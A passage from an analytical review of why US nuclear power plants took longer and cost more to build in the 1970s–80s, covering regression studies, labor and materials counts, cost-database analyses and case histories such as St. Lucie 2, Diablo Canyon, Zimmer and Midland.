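The only measurable saving in construction time depended on manufacturers keeping a stock of standard parts. They would do so only if they trusted the NRC not to change the designs, and Ehrlich doubted that they would. The NRC then had more than 100 unresolved safety issues, and its staff thought settling about 30 of them could significantly improve safety. Without the stock of parts, the bill would have saved 12 to 18 months, all of it in licensing and most of it not before the mid-1980s. Rivlin told the subcommittee that the NRC could achieve half of the expected savings with its existing powers.

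Ehrlich also considered a "full push" for nuclear power, modeled on Western European practice. The Energy Department would issue the licenses, the NRC would review only radiation hazards, and the public would have little or no part in the process. He estimated that this would shorten licensing by 18 months, to about a year. Construction would still take six years or more.

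## Statistical studies of construction time and cost

Surveys depend on what utilities and regulators say caused a delay. From the late 1970s, several researchers instead used regressions to relate plants' construction time and cost to each reactor's size, date and builder. They found that larger reactors took longer to build, and that slow projects used more labor and materials than fast ones. They could not tell how much of the slowdown came from regulation and how much from management.

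### How a regression works, and why this one is hard

Suppose large reactors took 110 months to build and small ones took 90, but most of the large ones also started later. The 20-month gap then mixes the effect of size with the effect of starting later. A regression in effect compares large and small reactors that started at about the same time, and early and late reactors of about the same size. A typical equation is:

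ln(construction time) = a + b × ln(size) + c × (start date) + other characteristics + error

Because of the logarithms, the coefficients work roughly as percentages. If b is 0.7, a reactor that is 1 percent larger takes about 0.7 percent longer to build.

The method works only if the characteristics vary separately. In American nuclear construction, the number of rules, the industry's experience and the size of reactors all increased over the same years. Reactors begun in the same year did differ in size, but they all faced the same federal rules and could draw on the same industry experience.

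Suppose construction time rose 3 percent a year for reactors of equal size. New rules might have added 3 percent a year while experience made no difference, or rules might have added 8 percent while experience saved 5. Economists call this an identification problem because both explanations fit the data equally well, and adding more reactors from the same years doesn't help to choose between them.

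### The first studies

William Mooz of the RAND Corporation did the first of these studies for the Energy Department. Mooz (1978), in *Cost analysis of light water reactor power plants*, analyzed the capital costs of 39 plants. He also studied how long 65 plants took from construction permit to operating license, all with permits issued between January 1966 and June 1972. The Energy Information Administration reprinted his results in its 1986 report:

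- Each year's delay in the permit date added about 4.5 months to construction.
- Each extra 100 megawatts added about 4 months.
- Each doubling of the number of reactors the architect-engineer had built saved about 5.5 months.
- Reactors from Babcock & Wilcox took 13 months longer than others.

By Mooz's estimate, a plant with a 1971 permit would take 18 months longer to build than one of the same size with a 1967 permit. Real costs also rose by about $140 per kilowatt with each later permit year. Mooz used the permit date to represent changing regulations and standards, but it could equally represent anything else that changed over those years, such as a shortage of skilled workers.

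In his 1981 book, Charles Komanoff used the total capacity of the American nuclear industry, instead of the date, to explain costs, on the theory that regulators tighten the rules as an industry grows. Across 46 reactors, nearly all completed between 1972 and 1978, each doubling of the industry's capacity was associated with a 49 percent rise in real cost per kilowatt, and each doubling of the architect-engineer's experience with a 7 percent fall. In a similar equation for construction time, covering 49 reactors, doubling a reactor's size was associated with a 28 percent increase.

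Komanoff's equation explained 92 percent of the variation in cost, but that doesn't confirm his theory, because industry capacity rose every year and so closely tracked the date. The yearly index of regulation that Soon Paik and William Schriver added to Mooz's model had the same problem. The Energy Information Administration later tried both industry capacity and a regulatory index on its own data, and neither predicted time or cost better than the start date did. EPRI's researchers also found that the date, industry capacity and the number of regulations in effect were about equally good predictors.

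Martin Zimmerman (1982) mainly studied how experience affected construction costs. His sample had 41 plants completed between 1968 and 1980, whose actual costs exceeded their owners' forecasts by 95 percent on average. According to Canterbery's *Cost savings from nuclear regulatory reform*, Zimmerman found that a builder's own experience reduced costs at nearly twice the rate of experience elsewhere in the industry. His estimate for industry experience is doubtful because he included the date in the same equation, and the two rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The estimate for builders is more credible because firms starting reactors in the same year had different amounts of experience.

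Komanoff's 1984 study compared 34 reactors that were all under construction in 1982, which partly avoids the problem of comparing reactors built in different years. Reactors engineered by Stone & Webster cost 30 percent more than the others, and costs were 7 percent lower for each reactor the utility had built before. Because the reactors faced much the same new rules at the same time, these differences suggest that the choice of firm mattered. But utilities did not choose their engineers at random, and a firm with difficult sites would look expensive. *Unmasking the Myth Brokers* (Komanoff 1986) attributes rising costs to both new safety requirements and builders' failure to manage construction around them.

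### The Energy Information Administration's regressions

The agency had better cost data than earlier researchers, including unpublished reports from utilities. It studied the cost of 67 reactors and the construction time of 70. It measured overnight cost, which leaves out interest and price rises during construction and so reflects the labor, materials, equipment and land that went into a plant.

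| Characteristic, with the others held constant | Construction time | Overnight cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor 1 percent larger | +0.7% | −0.6% |
| Construction begun one year later | No clear effect | +9% |
| Construction 1 percent longer | n/a | +1.2% |
| First or only reactor at the site | No clear effect | +41% |
| Plant in the South or Southwest | No clear effect | −10% |
| Utility managed its own construction | No clear effect | −35% |

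The equations explained 83 percent of the variation in cost but only 30 percent of the variation in construction time, so most of the differences in construction time came from factors the agency had not measured. Of the characteristics it did measure, only size had a clear effect on construction time.

The start date had no clear effect on construction time over the whole period because an early rise and a later fall nearly canceled out. When the agency estimated separate trends before and after 1972, it found that construction time rose with later start dates in the first period and fell in the second. In its summary, the agency put the earlier rise at about 3 percent a year.

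That figure does not match the agency's table of results, where the coefficient is equivalent to about 7 percent a year, with a margin of error from roughly 3 to 12 percent. Seven percent also fits the average construction times better. The reactors begun in 1970–71 started about four years later than those begun in 1966–67 and were 11 percent larger. Applying the table's coefficients for date and size to the earlier group's average of 91 months gives 131 months for the later group, whose actual average was 132. Replacing 7 percent with 3 percent a year gives 111.

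The fall after 1972 is less certain. Builders may have learned to deal with the rules faster than regulators added new ones, as the agency suggested. But the agency excluded unfinished reactors, which alone could produce a downward trend.

### How much of the slowdown came from larger reactors

The average capacity of the reactors on the agency's list rose 17 percent, from 911 megawatts for those begun in 1966–67 to 1,070 for those begun in 1974–75. By the agency's estimate of the effect of size, this would lengthen construction by about 11 months of the total increase of 41, though the margin of error on the 11 months runs from about 5 to 18.

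Physical work accounted for only part of those 11 months. The agency thought large projects might also be harder to manage and attract stricter regulatory scrutiny. Utilities may also have been more likely to slow down a large reactor when demand weakened, since finishing it would have left them with more spare capacity. When the agency divided its sample at 850 megawatts, it found no clear effect of size within either group, probably because most reactors in each group were similar in size.

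Size also affected cost in two opposite ways. Take a reactor of 800 megawatts that costs $1,000 per kilowatt and needs 100 months to build, and compare it with one of 1,000 megawatts, which is 25 percent larger:

1. If both took the same time to build, the larger reactor would cost 12 percent less per kilowatt, or $880.
2. But the larger reactor takes 18 percent longer, or 118 months.
3. Construction that is 18 percent longer goes with a cost 22 percent higher, which brings $880 up to about $1,074.

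The larger reactor costs about 7 percent more per kilowatt, and its total cost rises from $800 million to about $1.07 billion. This is good evidence that utilities did not get the savings they expected from larger reactors. It is weak evidence that larger reactors cost more per kilowatt, because the standard error of the 7 percent is also about 7 percentage points, if the errors in the three estimates are independent.

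The same two effects help explain why engineers and economists disagreed about large reactors. *Theory and Evidence for Using the Economy-of-Scale Law in Power Plant Economics* (Phung 1987) collected both kinds of estimate. Engineers usually assumed that a plant's total cost rises with its capacity raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.6, so doubling the capacity would raise the total cost by only 32 to 52 percent. They were pricing a given design under fixed rules. Economists used the final costs, which included the effects of new rules and long delays.

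Cantor and Hewlett, both main contributors to the agency's report, studied the question again two years later in *The economics of nuclear power* (1988). According to Canterbery's summary, they found that doubling a reactor's size reduced overnight cost by 47 percent, but that longer construction offset most of the saving.

| Estimate | Change in cost per kilowatt if size doubles | Construction time held constant? |
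|---|---|---|
| Engineering estimates collected by Phung | −24% to −34% | Yes, in effect |
| Energy Information Administration | −33% | Yes |
| Cantor and Hewlett | −47% | Yes |
| Mooz, first study | −19% | No |
| Mooz, second study | No change | No |
| Komanoff's 1981 book | −13% | No |
| Energy Information Administration, both effects combined | +25% | No |

The savings from building larger reactors are large in studies that hold construction time constant and small or absent in those that let it vary. In *Economies of Scale in Nuclear Power Generation*, Krautmann and Solow (1988) also concluded that larger reactors were unlikely to reduce costs, and that a utility wanting a lot of power would do better to build several reactors at one plant.

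### Why slow projects cost more

A 1 percent longer build went with a 1.2 percent higher overnight cost. The agency had removed interest and inflation from overnight cost, so the extra interest on slow projects cannot explain the increase. A longer schedule should not by itself require more labor, because if ten workers can do a job in two months, five should be able to do it in four, for the same number of hours. Something about slow projects made them use more labor and materials.

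The agency suggested several reasons why a longer schedule can raise costs. A contractor that runs out of work for its pipefitters must either lay them off and rehire later or pay them to wait. Workers and managers lose morale when the completion date keeps moving. A long project also faces more rule changes and the rework they cause. Shortening a schedule can also raise costs, because rushing requires overtime and higher wages.

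The agency had no measure of any of these, so it used construction time as a proxy for all of them. It warned that shortening the schedule would not save money by itself. A utility that hired a second shift while regulators kept changing the design might finish sooner but pay more. Longer construction might no longer be associated with higher overnight cost if regulators stopped changing the design.

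Utilities that planned longer projects did not forecast higher overnight costs in the estimates they made at the start of construction. Whatever made slow projects expensive was therefore probably something the utilities had not foreseen. This could have been new regulations, but it could also have been builders' mistakes.

High costs might also have lengthened construction, if utilities slowed down projects that had become too expensive. The agency tested this by estimating time and cost together, and found that overnight cost had no clear effect on construction time. The test had to assume that local wages affected only cost and that regional demand for electricity affected only time. The first assumption is doubtful, because a shortage of welders can both raise their wages and delay a plant.

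Longer construction accounts for less than half of the rise in cost. Average overnight cost, in 1982 dollars, rose from $623 per kilowatt for reactors begun in 1966–67 to $2,346 for those begun in 1974–75. Under the agency's coefficients, the 45 percent increase in construction time is associated with a 57 percent increase in cost, while starting eight years later is associated with a doubling of cost even if construction takes no longer. Much of the extra cost may therefore have come from more demanding initial designs, as well as from changes during construction.

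### Utilities that managed their own construction

Most utilities hired an outside firm to manage construction. According to the Energy Information Administration, those that managed it themselves had overnight costs about 35 percent lower, but there was no clear difference in construction time. Their costs also fell as they gained experience, whereas the agency found no link between experience and cost for outside contractors.

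In the agency's equation, the 35 percent saving is for a utility with unlimited experience. The same coefficients imply a saving of 23 percent for a utility with 50 reactor-years of construction experience, compared with an equally experienced contractor, and no saving for a utility with fewer than about 18 reactor-years.

The result also depends mainly on two companies, Duke Power and Commonwealth Edison, which may have had other advantages. Pacific Gas and Electric managed its own construction at Diablo Canyon, but among the sample's reactors begun in 1968, only Shoreham cost more per kilowatt than the first reactor there. Komanoff had reached the opposite conclusion in his 1981 book. In his sample, the six reactors that utilities had designed and built themselves cost more than the other 40.

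Zimmerman proposed another explanation for the difference. An experienced contractor could build more cheaply, charge the same price and keep the savings as profit, while a regulated utility had to pass its savings on to customers. If so, outside contractors may have learned as much as the utilities did, but their learning would not have lowered the price utilities paid for a plant.

Duke and Commonwealth Edison may well have been better managers, but the regressions give little reason to think that other utilities would have finished sooner if they had taken over construction, especially since most had built few reactors.

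### Separating regulation from management

By the time of Canterbery's study, utilities were asking for standard designs, sites approved in advance, a single license and simpler hearings. They also wanted states to stop reviewing whether past construction spending had been prudent. The study's model used construction time to measure the effects of delay, and adjusted costs for regional differences in wages and materials.

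Canterbery acknowledged that an unusually long project might have an incompetent team and that a short one might have a very good team. This limits what such a model can establish about reform, because the coefficient on construction time does not separate the effect of poor workmanship from other causes of delay. If slow plants cost $500 million more than fast ones and half of that came from poor workmanship, a new licensing law would not save that half.

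The Energy Information Administration considered this separation essential for policy and called for detailed histories of each reactor that traced design changes, rework and scheduling problems to their causes. To be useful, such a history would have to record who asked for each change and why, how much of the plant had already been built, how many hours the change took, and whether the work was on the critical path.

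Researchers could also study rules that applied to only some reactors. If a rule covered only boiling water reactors, they could compare those reactors with pressurized water reactors under construction in the same months. If the boiling water reactors then slowed down more, the passing of time could not explain the difference, although a problem specific to their design still might. Researchers could make similar comparisons between countries, because national rules changed at different times.

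Researchers would also need each utility's demand forecast and spare capacity. The agency looked for these data but could not get them for every plant, so its construction times include months when owners were deliberately building slowly.

Benson's 2022 count of amendments to safety reports partly provided the kind of data the agency wanted, but it did not fully separate regulators' changes from owners' changes.

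## Counts of labor, materials and engineering hours

Nuclear plants due to open in the early 1980s needed about six times as much craft labor per kilowatt as a plant started in 1967. The regressions showed that slow projects used more labor and materials, but not what the extra hours were spent on. Engineers learned more by counting hours, cable and concrete. Plants used more material, but labor grew much faster because crews took longer to install each foot of cable or yard of concrete and sometimes had to install it twice.

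### Hours and cable

In June 1982 John Crowley and Jerry Griffith published such counts in the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International*. Crowley worked for United Engineers & Constructors, a Philadelphia firm that designed power plants and estimated their costs for the government. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* gives figures from their article and from related studies for the Energy Department.

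| Input | Earlier plant | Later plants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft labor (hours per kilowatt) | 3.5 (started in 1967) | 21.6 (average of 16 due in 1982–85) | 6.2 |
| Field and engineering services (hours per kilowatt) | 1.3 (1967) | 9.2 (1980) | 7.1 |
| Cable (feet per megawatt) | 2,000 (1971) | 5,000 (average of 8 due in 1982–85) | 2.5 |

For a 1,000-megawatt plant, craft labor (manual work by trades such as pipefitters and electricians) increased by about 18 million hours. Engineering and field services (non-manual work, including design and site supervision) increased by about 8 million hours.

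The ratios are probably somewhat too high, because the earlier figures are engineers' estimates for a typical plant, while the later figures for craft labor and cable come from plants under construction. An estimate can easily leave out the rework and wasted time that occur on real projects.

Labor clearly grew faster than materials. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an essay from a Washington think tank, cites an Oak Ridge estimate that material volumes generally rose by 25 to 50 percent between the early 1970s and 1980. Cable rose much more, but still less than labor.

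Craft labor also varied widely among plants of the same generation, from 15 to 33 hours per kilowatt across 16 plants due in 1982–86. Even the plant with the least labor used more than four times the 1967 figure, so nearly two-thirds of the rise from 3.5 to 21.6 hours was common to the whole group. Stricter rules could explain that part, since they applied to every plant. The rest varied from plant to plant, which suggests that it came from management, site conditions or how much of the plant was already built when the rules changed.

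IFP also cites a 1980 study that attributed a 137 percent rise in labor requirements between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation. That increase would raise the 1967 figure to 8.3 hours per kilowatt. Later rules or other causes would have to account for the remaining 13 hours. The changes required after Three Mile Island added an estimated 10 percent to the labor cost of a new plant, far too little to explain the remainder, although they cost more at plants already half built.

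### The Energy Department's model plants

Much of the later research relies on the Energy Economic Data Base, which United Engineers started for the Energy Department in 1978 and at first updated every year. It contains cost estimates for model power plants, all on the same imaginary site, called Middletown. An estimate could run to 10,000 lines of equipment, materials and labor hours, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Phase VI Update (1983) Report for the Energy Economic Data Base Program* (1984). Each update used the rules, wages and productivity of its own date, and left out interest and contingencies.

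Researchers can compare one year with another line by line because the site and the accounting stay the same. But the plants are models, and their hours are the firm's judgment of typical experience rather than records from a particular site.

The firm estimated, in figures IFP reproduces, that labor costs rose 18.7 percent a year from 1976 to 1988, compared with 7.7 percent for materials and 5.5 percent for prices in general. At those rates, labor became almost eight times as expensive over the twelve years, and materials about 2.4 times. More than half of the labor cost went to engineers, supervisors, inspectors and other professionals.

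The 1983 update warned that the cost gap between the best and worst plants was widening, so a median hid what the better builders had achieved. United Engineers and Constructors' *Phase 9 update (1987) report for the Energy Economic Data Base Program* included two versions of a 1,144-megawatt pressurized water reactor entering service in 1987. The first, representing median experience, took 98 months to build and cost $2.53 billion before interest. The second, representing a small group of plants at the low end of the cost range, took 72 months and cost $1.46 billion.

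The physicist Bernard Cohen compared the labor costs of the two. The table groups his three craft trades together.

| Labor cost (1987 dollars per kilowatt) | Better plant | Median plant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft labor | 239 | 440 | 201 |
| Engineering | 170 | 410 | 240 |
| Field supervision | 65 | 320 | 255 |
| Construction services | 86 | 170 | 84 |
| Other professional staff | 27 | 58 | 31 |
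| Insurance and taxes | 65 | 115 | 50 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 660 | 1,520 | 860 |

The total gap between the two plants is about $940 per kilowatt, so labor accounts for roughly nine-tenths of it. Engineering and field supervision make up more than half. Supervision cost almost five times as much at the median plant as at the better one, while craft labor cost less than twice as much.

Both plants had to satisfy the same regulator in the same year, so the strictness of the rules cannot by itself explain the difference. The timing of rule changes might explain it, because a late change meant more rework at a plant that was further along. The firm selected the better plants for their low cost, so that group probably includes some that were lucky as well as some that were well run.

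### Splitting up the cost increase

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, used the database to find out which parts of a plant had become more expensive. They took a plant with a standard Westinghouse reactor, divided its overnight cost into 61 accounts, and compared 1976 with 1987:

account's share of the increase = change in the account's cost / change in the plant's total cost

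Costs rose even though the reactor design had not changed. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, made up 72 percent of the increase. The other 28 percent was for equipment, materials and the labor to install them.

Repeating a design did not make plants cheaper either. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the four reactor designs that American utilities had built most and found that costs rose over time for each. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest, though only the reactors were standard, not the rest of the plant.

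The accounts show where the increase occurred but not why. In 1988, United Engineers attributed it to the spread of regulations and codes, designers' reactions to them, rework where components obstructed each other, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale. The firm had long experience of building power plants, but because its business was designing them, it had some reason to stress regulation. It did not estimate how much each factor had added.

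To learn more about the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building because they could take its dimensions from published drawings. They needed a way to divide a cost increase among several factors that had changed at once.

Suppose workers earning $20 an hour place 1,000 cubic meters of concrete at half a cubic meter per labor hour. The labor costs $40,000. Some years later the wage is $30 and they place a quarter of a cubic meter per labor hour, so the same job costs $120,000. The higher wage alone would have added $20,000, and the slower work alone $40,000. The remaining $20,000 of the increase comes from the two changes combined, and there is no obvious way to divide it between them.

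Their method divides the whole increase in proportion to the logarithm of each change:

contribution of a cause = L × ln(factor by which that cause multiplied the cost)

L = (new cost − old cost) / ln(new cost / old cost)

Here L is about $72,800. The higher wage multiplied the cost by 1.5, so it contributes $29,500. The slower work doubled the cost, so it contributes $50,500, and the two add up to exactly $80,000. For the containment building, the researchers repeated this calculation for each component and added up the results.

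Between 1976 and 1987, the design of the containment building stayed the same, but the amount of steel that crews installed per labor hour fell by 40 percent, and the amount of concrete by 50 percent. This decline in productivity was the main reason the building's direct cost rose in those years. Productivity in American construction as a whole fell by only about 14 percent over the period studied.

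The rates at nuclear plants fell most sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island. That fits the account in which the accident changed everything on site. But the rates come from the database's model plants, so some of the drop may only reflect estimators revising their assumptions that year.

### The 30 percent figure

Eash-Gates and colleagues also estimated how much of the increase in the containment building's cost came from safety requirements, this time from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting work on site, and another 30 percent to research and development, which included redesigning the building. They attributed the remaining 40 percent or so to other declines in site performance, such as those caused by poor morale or missing materials.

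IFP wrongly gives the first of these figures as the minimum share of the 1976–1988 rise in plant costs that regulation caused. The figure covers only the direct cost of one building, which was 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, and about four-fifths of the increase it measures came after 1987, when Westinghouse adopted a new design with a much thicker steel shell.

The figure also depends on how the researchers classified each change. They used patents, journal articles and a worker survey, but some changes fit several categories. For example, they counted part of the productivity loss from new quality-assurance programs as research and development, though NRC rules had prompted the programs. A broader definition of regulation would give it a larger share. For the rise in whole-plant costs up to 1987, the 72 percent share for indirect costs is better supported, but it does not separate regulation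 from management.

### How craft workers lost their time

Utilities had often blamed poor labor productivity when agencies asked why plants were late. In 1980, Sebastian and Borcherding published a survey that asked the craft workers themselves. The table gives the hours these workers lost each week to waiting and crowding, from Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, and the figure for rework from IFP.

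| Cause | Hours lost per worker per week |
|---|---|
| Materials not available | 6.80 |
| Redoing work | 5.75 |
| Overcrowded work areas | 4.62 |
| Tools not available | 4.28 |
| Coordination with other crews | 3.54 |
| Inspection delays | 2.61 |
| Instructions | 2.27 |
| Total | 29.87 |

Workers had only about ten hours of productive work in a 40-hour week. The most common complaints were about supplies and coordination, which are the site managers' responsibility. Inspection delays accounted for less than a tenth of the lost time.

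Regulation probably caused more of the loss than that, because workers could see only the immediate problem. A pipefitter without a pipe might be waiting for a late supplier, or for an engineer who was redesigning the pipe to meet a new rule. Workers also reported that crews had to remove and reinstall work because inspectors read the same plans and codes differently. The table would record those hours as rework.

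Because so little of the week was productive, crews would have raised their productive time by a quarter if they had worked through the 2.6 hours of inspection delays. But they might have spent some of those hours waiting for tools instead. The survey also doesn't compare nuclear plants with other large construction sites, which waste time too, so it doesn't show how much of the 30 hours was specific to nuclear plants.

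### Why institutional delay cannot simply be subtracted

As construction took longer, engineering hours per kilowatt rose sevenfold and craft hours sixfold. Some plants stood idle while their owners waited for permission, but people spent much of the added time designing, welding and checking. Subtracting institutional delay from the eleven years of construction is therefore not a reasonable way to estimate how long the engineering and physical work had to take.

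Some of that work existed only because of rules. Recalculating the load on an anchor bolt after an NRC bulletin, for example, is real engineering. If researchers count those hours as engineering, regulation looks unimportant, but counting them as institutional delay makes the engineering look quicker than it was under any rules that then applied.

How much time a reform would save depends on what it changes. The fire rule on separating cables, for example, may require longer routes and more cable even when a utility knows the rule in advance, and a utility that learns of it after installing the cable must install it again. Stable rules would prevent only the second installation, and faster hearings would reduce neither kind of work. Dropping the rule would eliminate both, but it would leave the plant exposed to a fire like the one at Browns Ferry.

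In the craft survey, rework of all kinds took 14 percent of the working week. Even if late rule changes had caused all of it, stable rules would have directly saved at most about a seventh of craft hours. They would also have saved the time crews lost to the crowding and missing materials that rework brought with it. Nobody measured that lost time, and it could easily be larger than the direct saving.

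The database's better plant took 72 months to build, even though it had to meet the rules of the 1980s. That is within the 60 to 80 months that EPRI found for plants with permits from 1966 to 1971. So strict rules alone did not make a ten-year build unavoidable, at least for the best builders.

### When extra effort lengthens the schedule

Counts of hours measure effort, and extra effort delays a plant only if the contractor can't add enough workers to absorb it and the job is on the critical path. Suppose a job takes 4,000 hours, or ten weeks for ten people working 40 hours a week, and rework raises it to 6,000 hours. In an open yard, the contractor can add five people and still finish in ten weeks. In a cramped room inside the containment, where only ten people fit, the job takes fifteen weeks. The plant opens five weeks later if that room is on the critical path, but on the same date if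 crews next door needed the extra five weeks anyway.

A few hours of work can also take weeks to complete. At Diablo Canyon, according to a description that IFP quotes, crews could not just move a component that was in the way of another. Someone had to tag the conflict, an engineer had to evaluate it, and the change had to be added to a drawing and approved. This took days or weeks, and there were thousands of such changes. Meanwhile the crew set up at another job, then later came back and set up again. A count of engineering hours would include very little of that waiting time.

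Across the industry, builders supplied most of the extra labor by hiring more people. The average reactor begun in 1966–67 had a capacity of 911 megawatts and took 91 months to build. At 3.5 hours per kilowatt and 160 working hours a month, that implies an average of about 220 craft workers on site. The average reactor begun in 1974–75 had a capacity of 1,070 megawatts and took 132 months, which at 21.6 hours per kilowatt implies about 1,100 workers. Total craft hours rose about sevenfold and the workforce about fivefold, while construction time rose by less than half. The figure of 3.5 hours per kilowatt may be too low, but even if it were twice as high, larger crews would still account for most of the growth in labor.

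Cost modelers sometimes use a simple rule for this relationship. Forsyth and colleagues took theirs from a study of several reactor designs, in which 5.4 times the labor hours went with 2.2 times the construction time:

new time / old time = 0.7 + 0.3 × (new labor hours / old labor hours)

The rule predicts that the sevenfold increase above would almost triple construction time, but construction time rose by 45 percent. A rule based on differences between designs therefore seems a poor guide to how construction time changed as one kind of plant took more and more labor to build.

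Forsyth and colleagues used the rule to explain the 26-month gap between the database's better and median plants. They assumed that workers at the median plant were 75 percent as productive, and calculated that rework increased the amount of work by 33 percent. Together these raise labor hours by 77 percent, which adds about 17 months under the rule. They attributed the other nine months to late equipment because it was the only cause left in their model.

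In their results, the regulator caused 22 percent of the extra cost but only 13 percent of the extra time, or a little over three months. They present the exercise as an illustration, and the regulator's share follows largely from their choice to blame it for all rework caused by unfinished designs. The comparison also leaves out any time that regulation added equally to both plants.

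## Histories of individual plants

St. Lucie 2 in Florida and Perry 1 in Ohio both received construction permits in May 1977, but St. Lucie 2 took 75 months to reach commercial operation and Perry 1 took 126. Both had to meet the same federal rules, so most of the gap must have come from something else, such as their designs, their owners' finances or their management. Plant histories are the best evidence on management, because they record what went wrong and in what order.

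| Reactor | Construction permit | Outcome | Months from permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Lucie 2 | May 1977 | Opened August 1983 | 75 |
| Perry 1 | May 1977 | Opened November 1987 | 126 |
| South Texas 1 | December 1975 | Opened August 1988 | 152 |
| Zimmer | October 1972 | Owner gave up nuclear plans January 1984 | 135 |
| Midland 1 and 2 | December 1972 | Cancelled July 1984 | 139 |
| Diablo Canyon 1 | April 1968 | Opened May 1985 | 205 |

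### St. Lucie 2

Florida Power & Light already had three reactors when major work on St. Lucie 2 began. Bechtel had built two of them, at Turkey Point, under turnkey contracts. Under the utility's supervision, the architect-engineer Ebasco had designed and built the third, St. Lucie 1, which opened in 1976. The utility used all three projects to train its own staff, according to Altman, Ankrum and Brach's 1984 NRC report to Congress, *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction* (NUREG-1055).

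A court injunction stopped early work on the second reactor in 1976. Altman and colleagues say the delay lasted nine months in one chapter and 15 in another. During the delay, the utility decided to manage construction itself, formed a joint team with Ebasco and wrote a detailed schedule. It also kept ordering equipment, so the manufacturers' drawings arrived before crews needed them. When construction resumed, the design was about 75 percent complete, compared with 50 percent or less on a typical project.

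The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued the construction permit for St. Lucie 2 in May 1977 and described the reactor's design as equivalent to that of St. Lucie 1. Ebasco estimated that three-quarters of the skilled workers and half of its own supervisors had come from the first reactor. The utility also brought in its operating staff much earlier than on previous projects, where operators had waited until the major systems were finished. About 60 operators took charge of St. Lucie 2 in stages over 18 months, which exposed faults while construction crews were still there to fix them.

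The utility stationed engineers near the NRC's headquarters to answer licensing questions quickly, and it set up task forces to work out how each expected rule change would affect construction. Relations with the regulator were good, but crews still had to redo work. After one NRC inspection, they reworked and reinspected 12,000 socket welds, which join small pipes to their fittings. They also repeated some inspections because the original records were inadequate.

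Even so, they went from first concrete to the cold pressure tests in 59 months, 35 months faster than the industry average. That is 37 percent less time, although Altman and colleagues say elsewhere that the plant took about half the average time. The reactor had received its permit less than two years before the Three Mile Island accident, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that the rules issued after the accident did not significantly delay it.

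The plant was still expensive. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* puts its cost at $1,700 per kilowatt in 1982 dollars, about 50 percent more than St. Lucie 1, even though the utility had meant the two to be identical apart from regulatory changes and better construction management. The comparison is in constant dollars, so general inflation can't explain the increase. Inexperience and a new design can't explain it either, so stricter rules are the most likely main cause. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* also reports that Commonwealth Edison, another experienced builder, expected its two Byron reactors to cost about 90 percent more than the two it had finished at Zion in 1973 and 1974.

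### Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric had largely completed the first Diablo Canyon reactor, on the California coast, by the mid-1970s. Fuel for both of the plant's reactors arrived in 1975 and 1976. But geologists had found an earthquake fault a few miles offshore after construction started, and federal requirements kept changing. Altman and colleagues list the main rounds of alterations:

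- 1973–75: crews moved electrical conduits and made other changes to protect against pipes breaking outside the containment building.
- 1978–79: they stiffened columns, braced tanks, revised piping and altered foundations to withstand a stronger earthquake.
- 1980: they changed cable areas and installed many concrete anchor bolts in response to the Browns Ferry fire.
- 1981: they added wiring, coolant monitors and other equipment required after Three Mile Island.

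Several times over about eight years, at least one of the two reactors was within a few months of loading fuel. Crews ran three rounds of tests on the first reactor at operating temperature and tested its containment for leaks three times. A plant finished in 1976 would have had to meet most of these requirements too, but through changes made after it had started earning money.

The utility then made a serious mistake of its own. The two reactors are mirror images. To find out how much an earthquake would shake the pipes, the utility sent a consultant a sketch that did not say which reactor it showed. The consultant correctly took it to be the second, but assumed that the first had the same layout. The results came back labeled for the first reactor, though they fit the second. The utility's engineers knew that the layouts were reversed, so they flipped the results before applying them to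 the second reactor, which left each reactor with the other's data.

The NRC had granted a low-power license in September 1981 and suspended it two months later, when the utility reported the error. The direct repairs were modest. Crews added braces and shock absorbers and strengthened some pipe supports. Checking the rest of the design took much longer. By early 1983, according to Altman and colleagues, the reviews had found no other significant deficiencies. But a year later, the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that it was not yet certain the plant could withstand the earthquake in its design requirements.

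The NRC allowed the reactor to start up in April 1984, 29 months after the suspension. Even if the drawing error caused all of that delay, it explains only about a seventh of the 205 months between permit and commercial operation. The earthquake fault, the changing rules and the long licensing fight had already made the plant years late.

### Zimmer and Midland

Seabrook and Shoreham had to wait for licenses after they were built. Zimmer and Midland were never finished as reactors, because their owners could not show that the plants were sound.

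Cincinnati Gas & Electric had no nuclear experience when it began the Zimmer plant on the Ohio River. It hired an experienced architect-engineer, Sargent & Lundy, but its constructor, Henry J. Kaiser, had never led construction of a commercial reactor. In November 1982, with the plant 97 percent complete, the NRC stopped the work. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the NRC cited deficiencies in 70 percent of the structural steel welds, poor records of welders' qualifications and unauthorized changes to documents.

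Missing records can be as serious as bad welds. If a utility cannot show who made a weld, what material they used and whether it passed inspection, someone has to examine it again, and by then it may be behind other equipment or inside a finished wall. A plant that is 97 percent complete can therefore still be years from a license.

The NRC made the utility hire a consultant, Torrey Pines Technology, to review how it had managed the Zimmer project. The consultant interviewed about 100 people and examined more than 3,200 documents. It found that the utility had run the project with a small staff and informal methods, as it had its coal projects, and had told everyone to spend as little time and money as possible on quality assurance. The utility's president did not have an accurate picture of the problems until 1981. In January 1984 the owners announced that they would convert the plant to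 burn coal.

At the Midland plant in Michigan, the building that housed the emergency diesel generators began to settle in 1978 because contractors had not properly compacted the soil fill beneath it. Poor fill also lay under parts of other safety-related buildings, so engineers had to plan new supports beneath structures that were already standing. The owner, Consumers Power, cancelled both reactors in July 1984, when they were about 85 percent complete and had cost about $4 billion. The building would have settled whatever the safety rules were, although the NRC's close supervision probably slowed the repairs.

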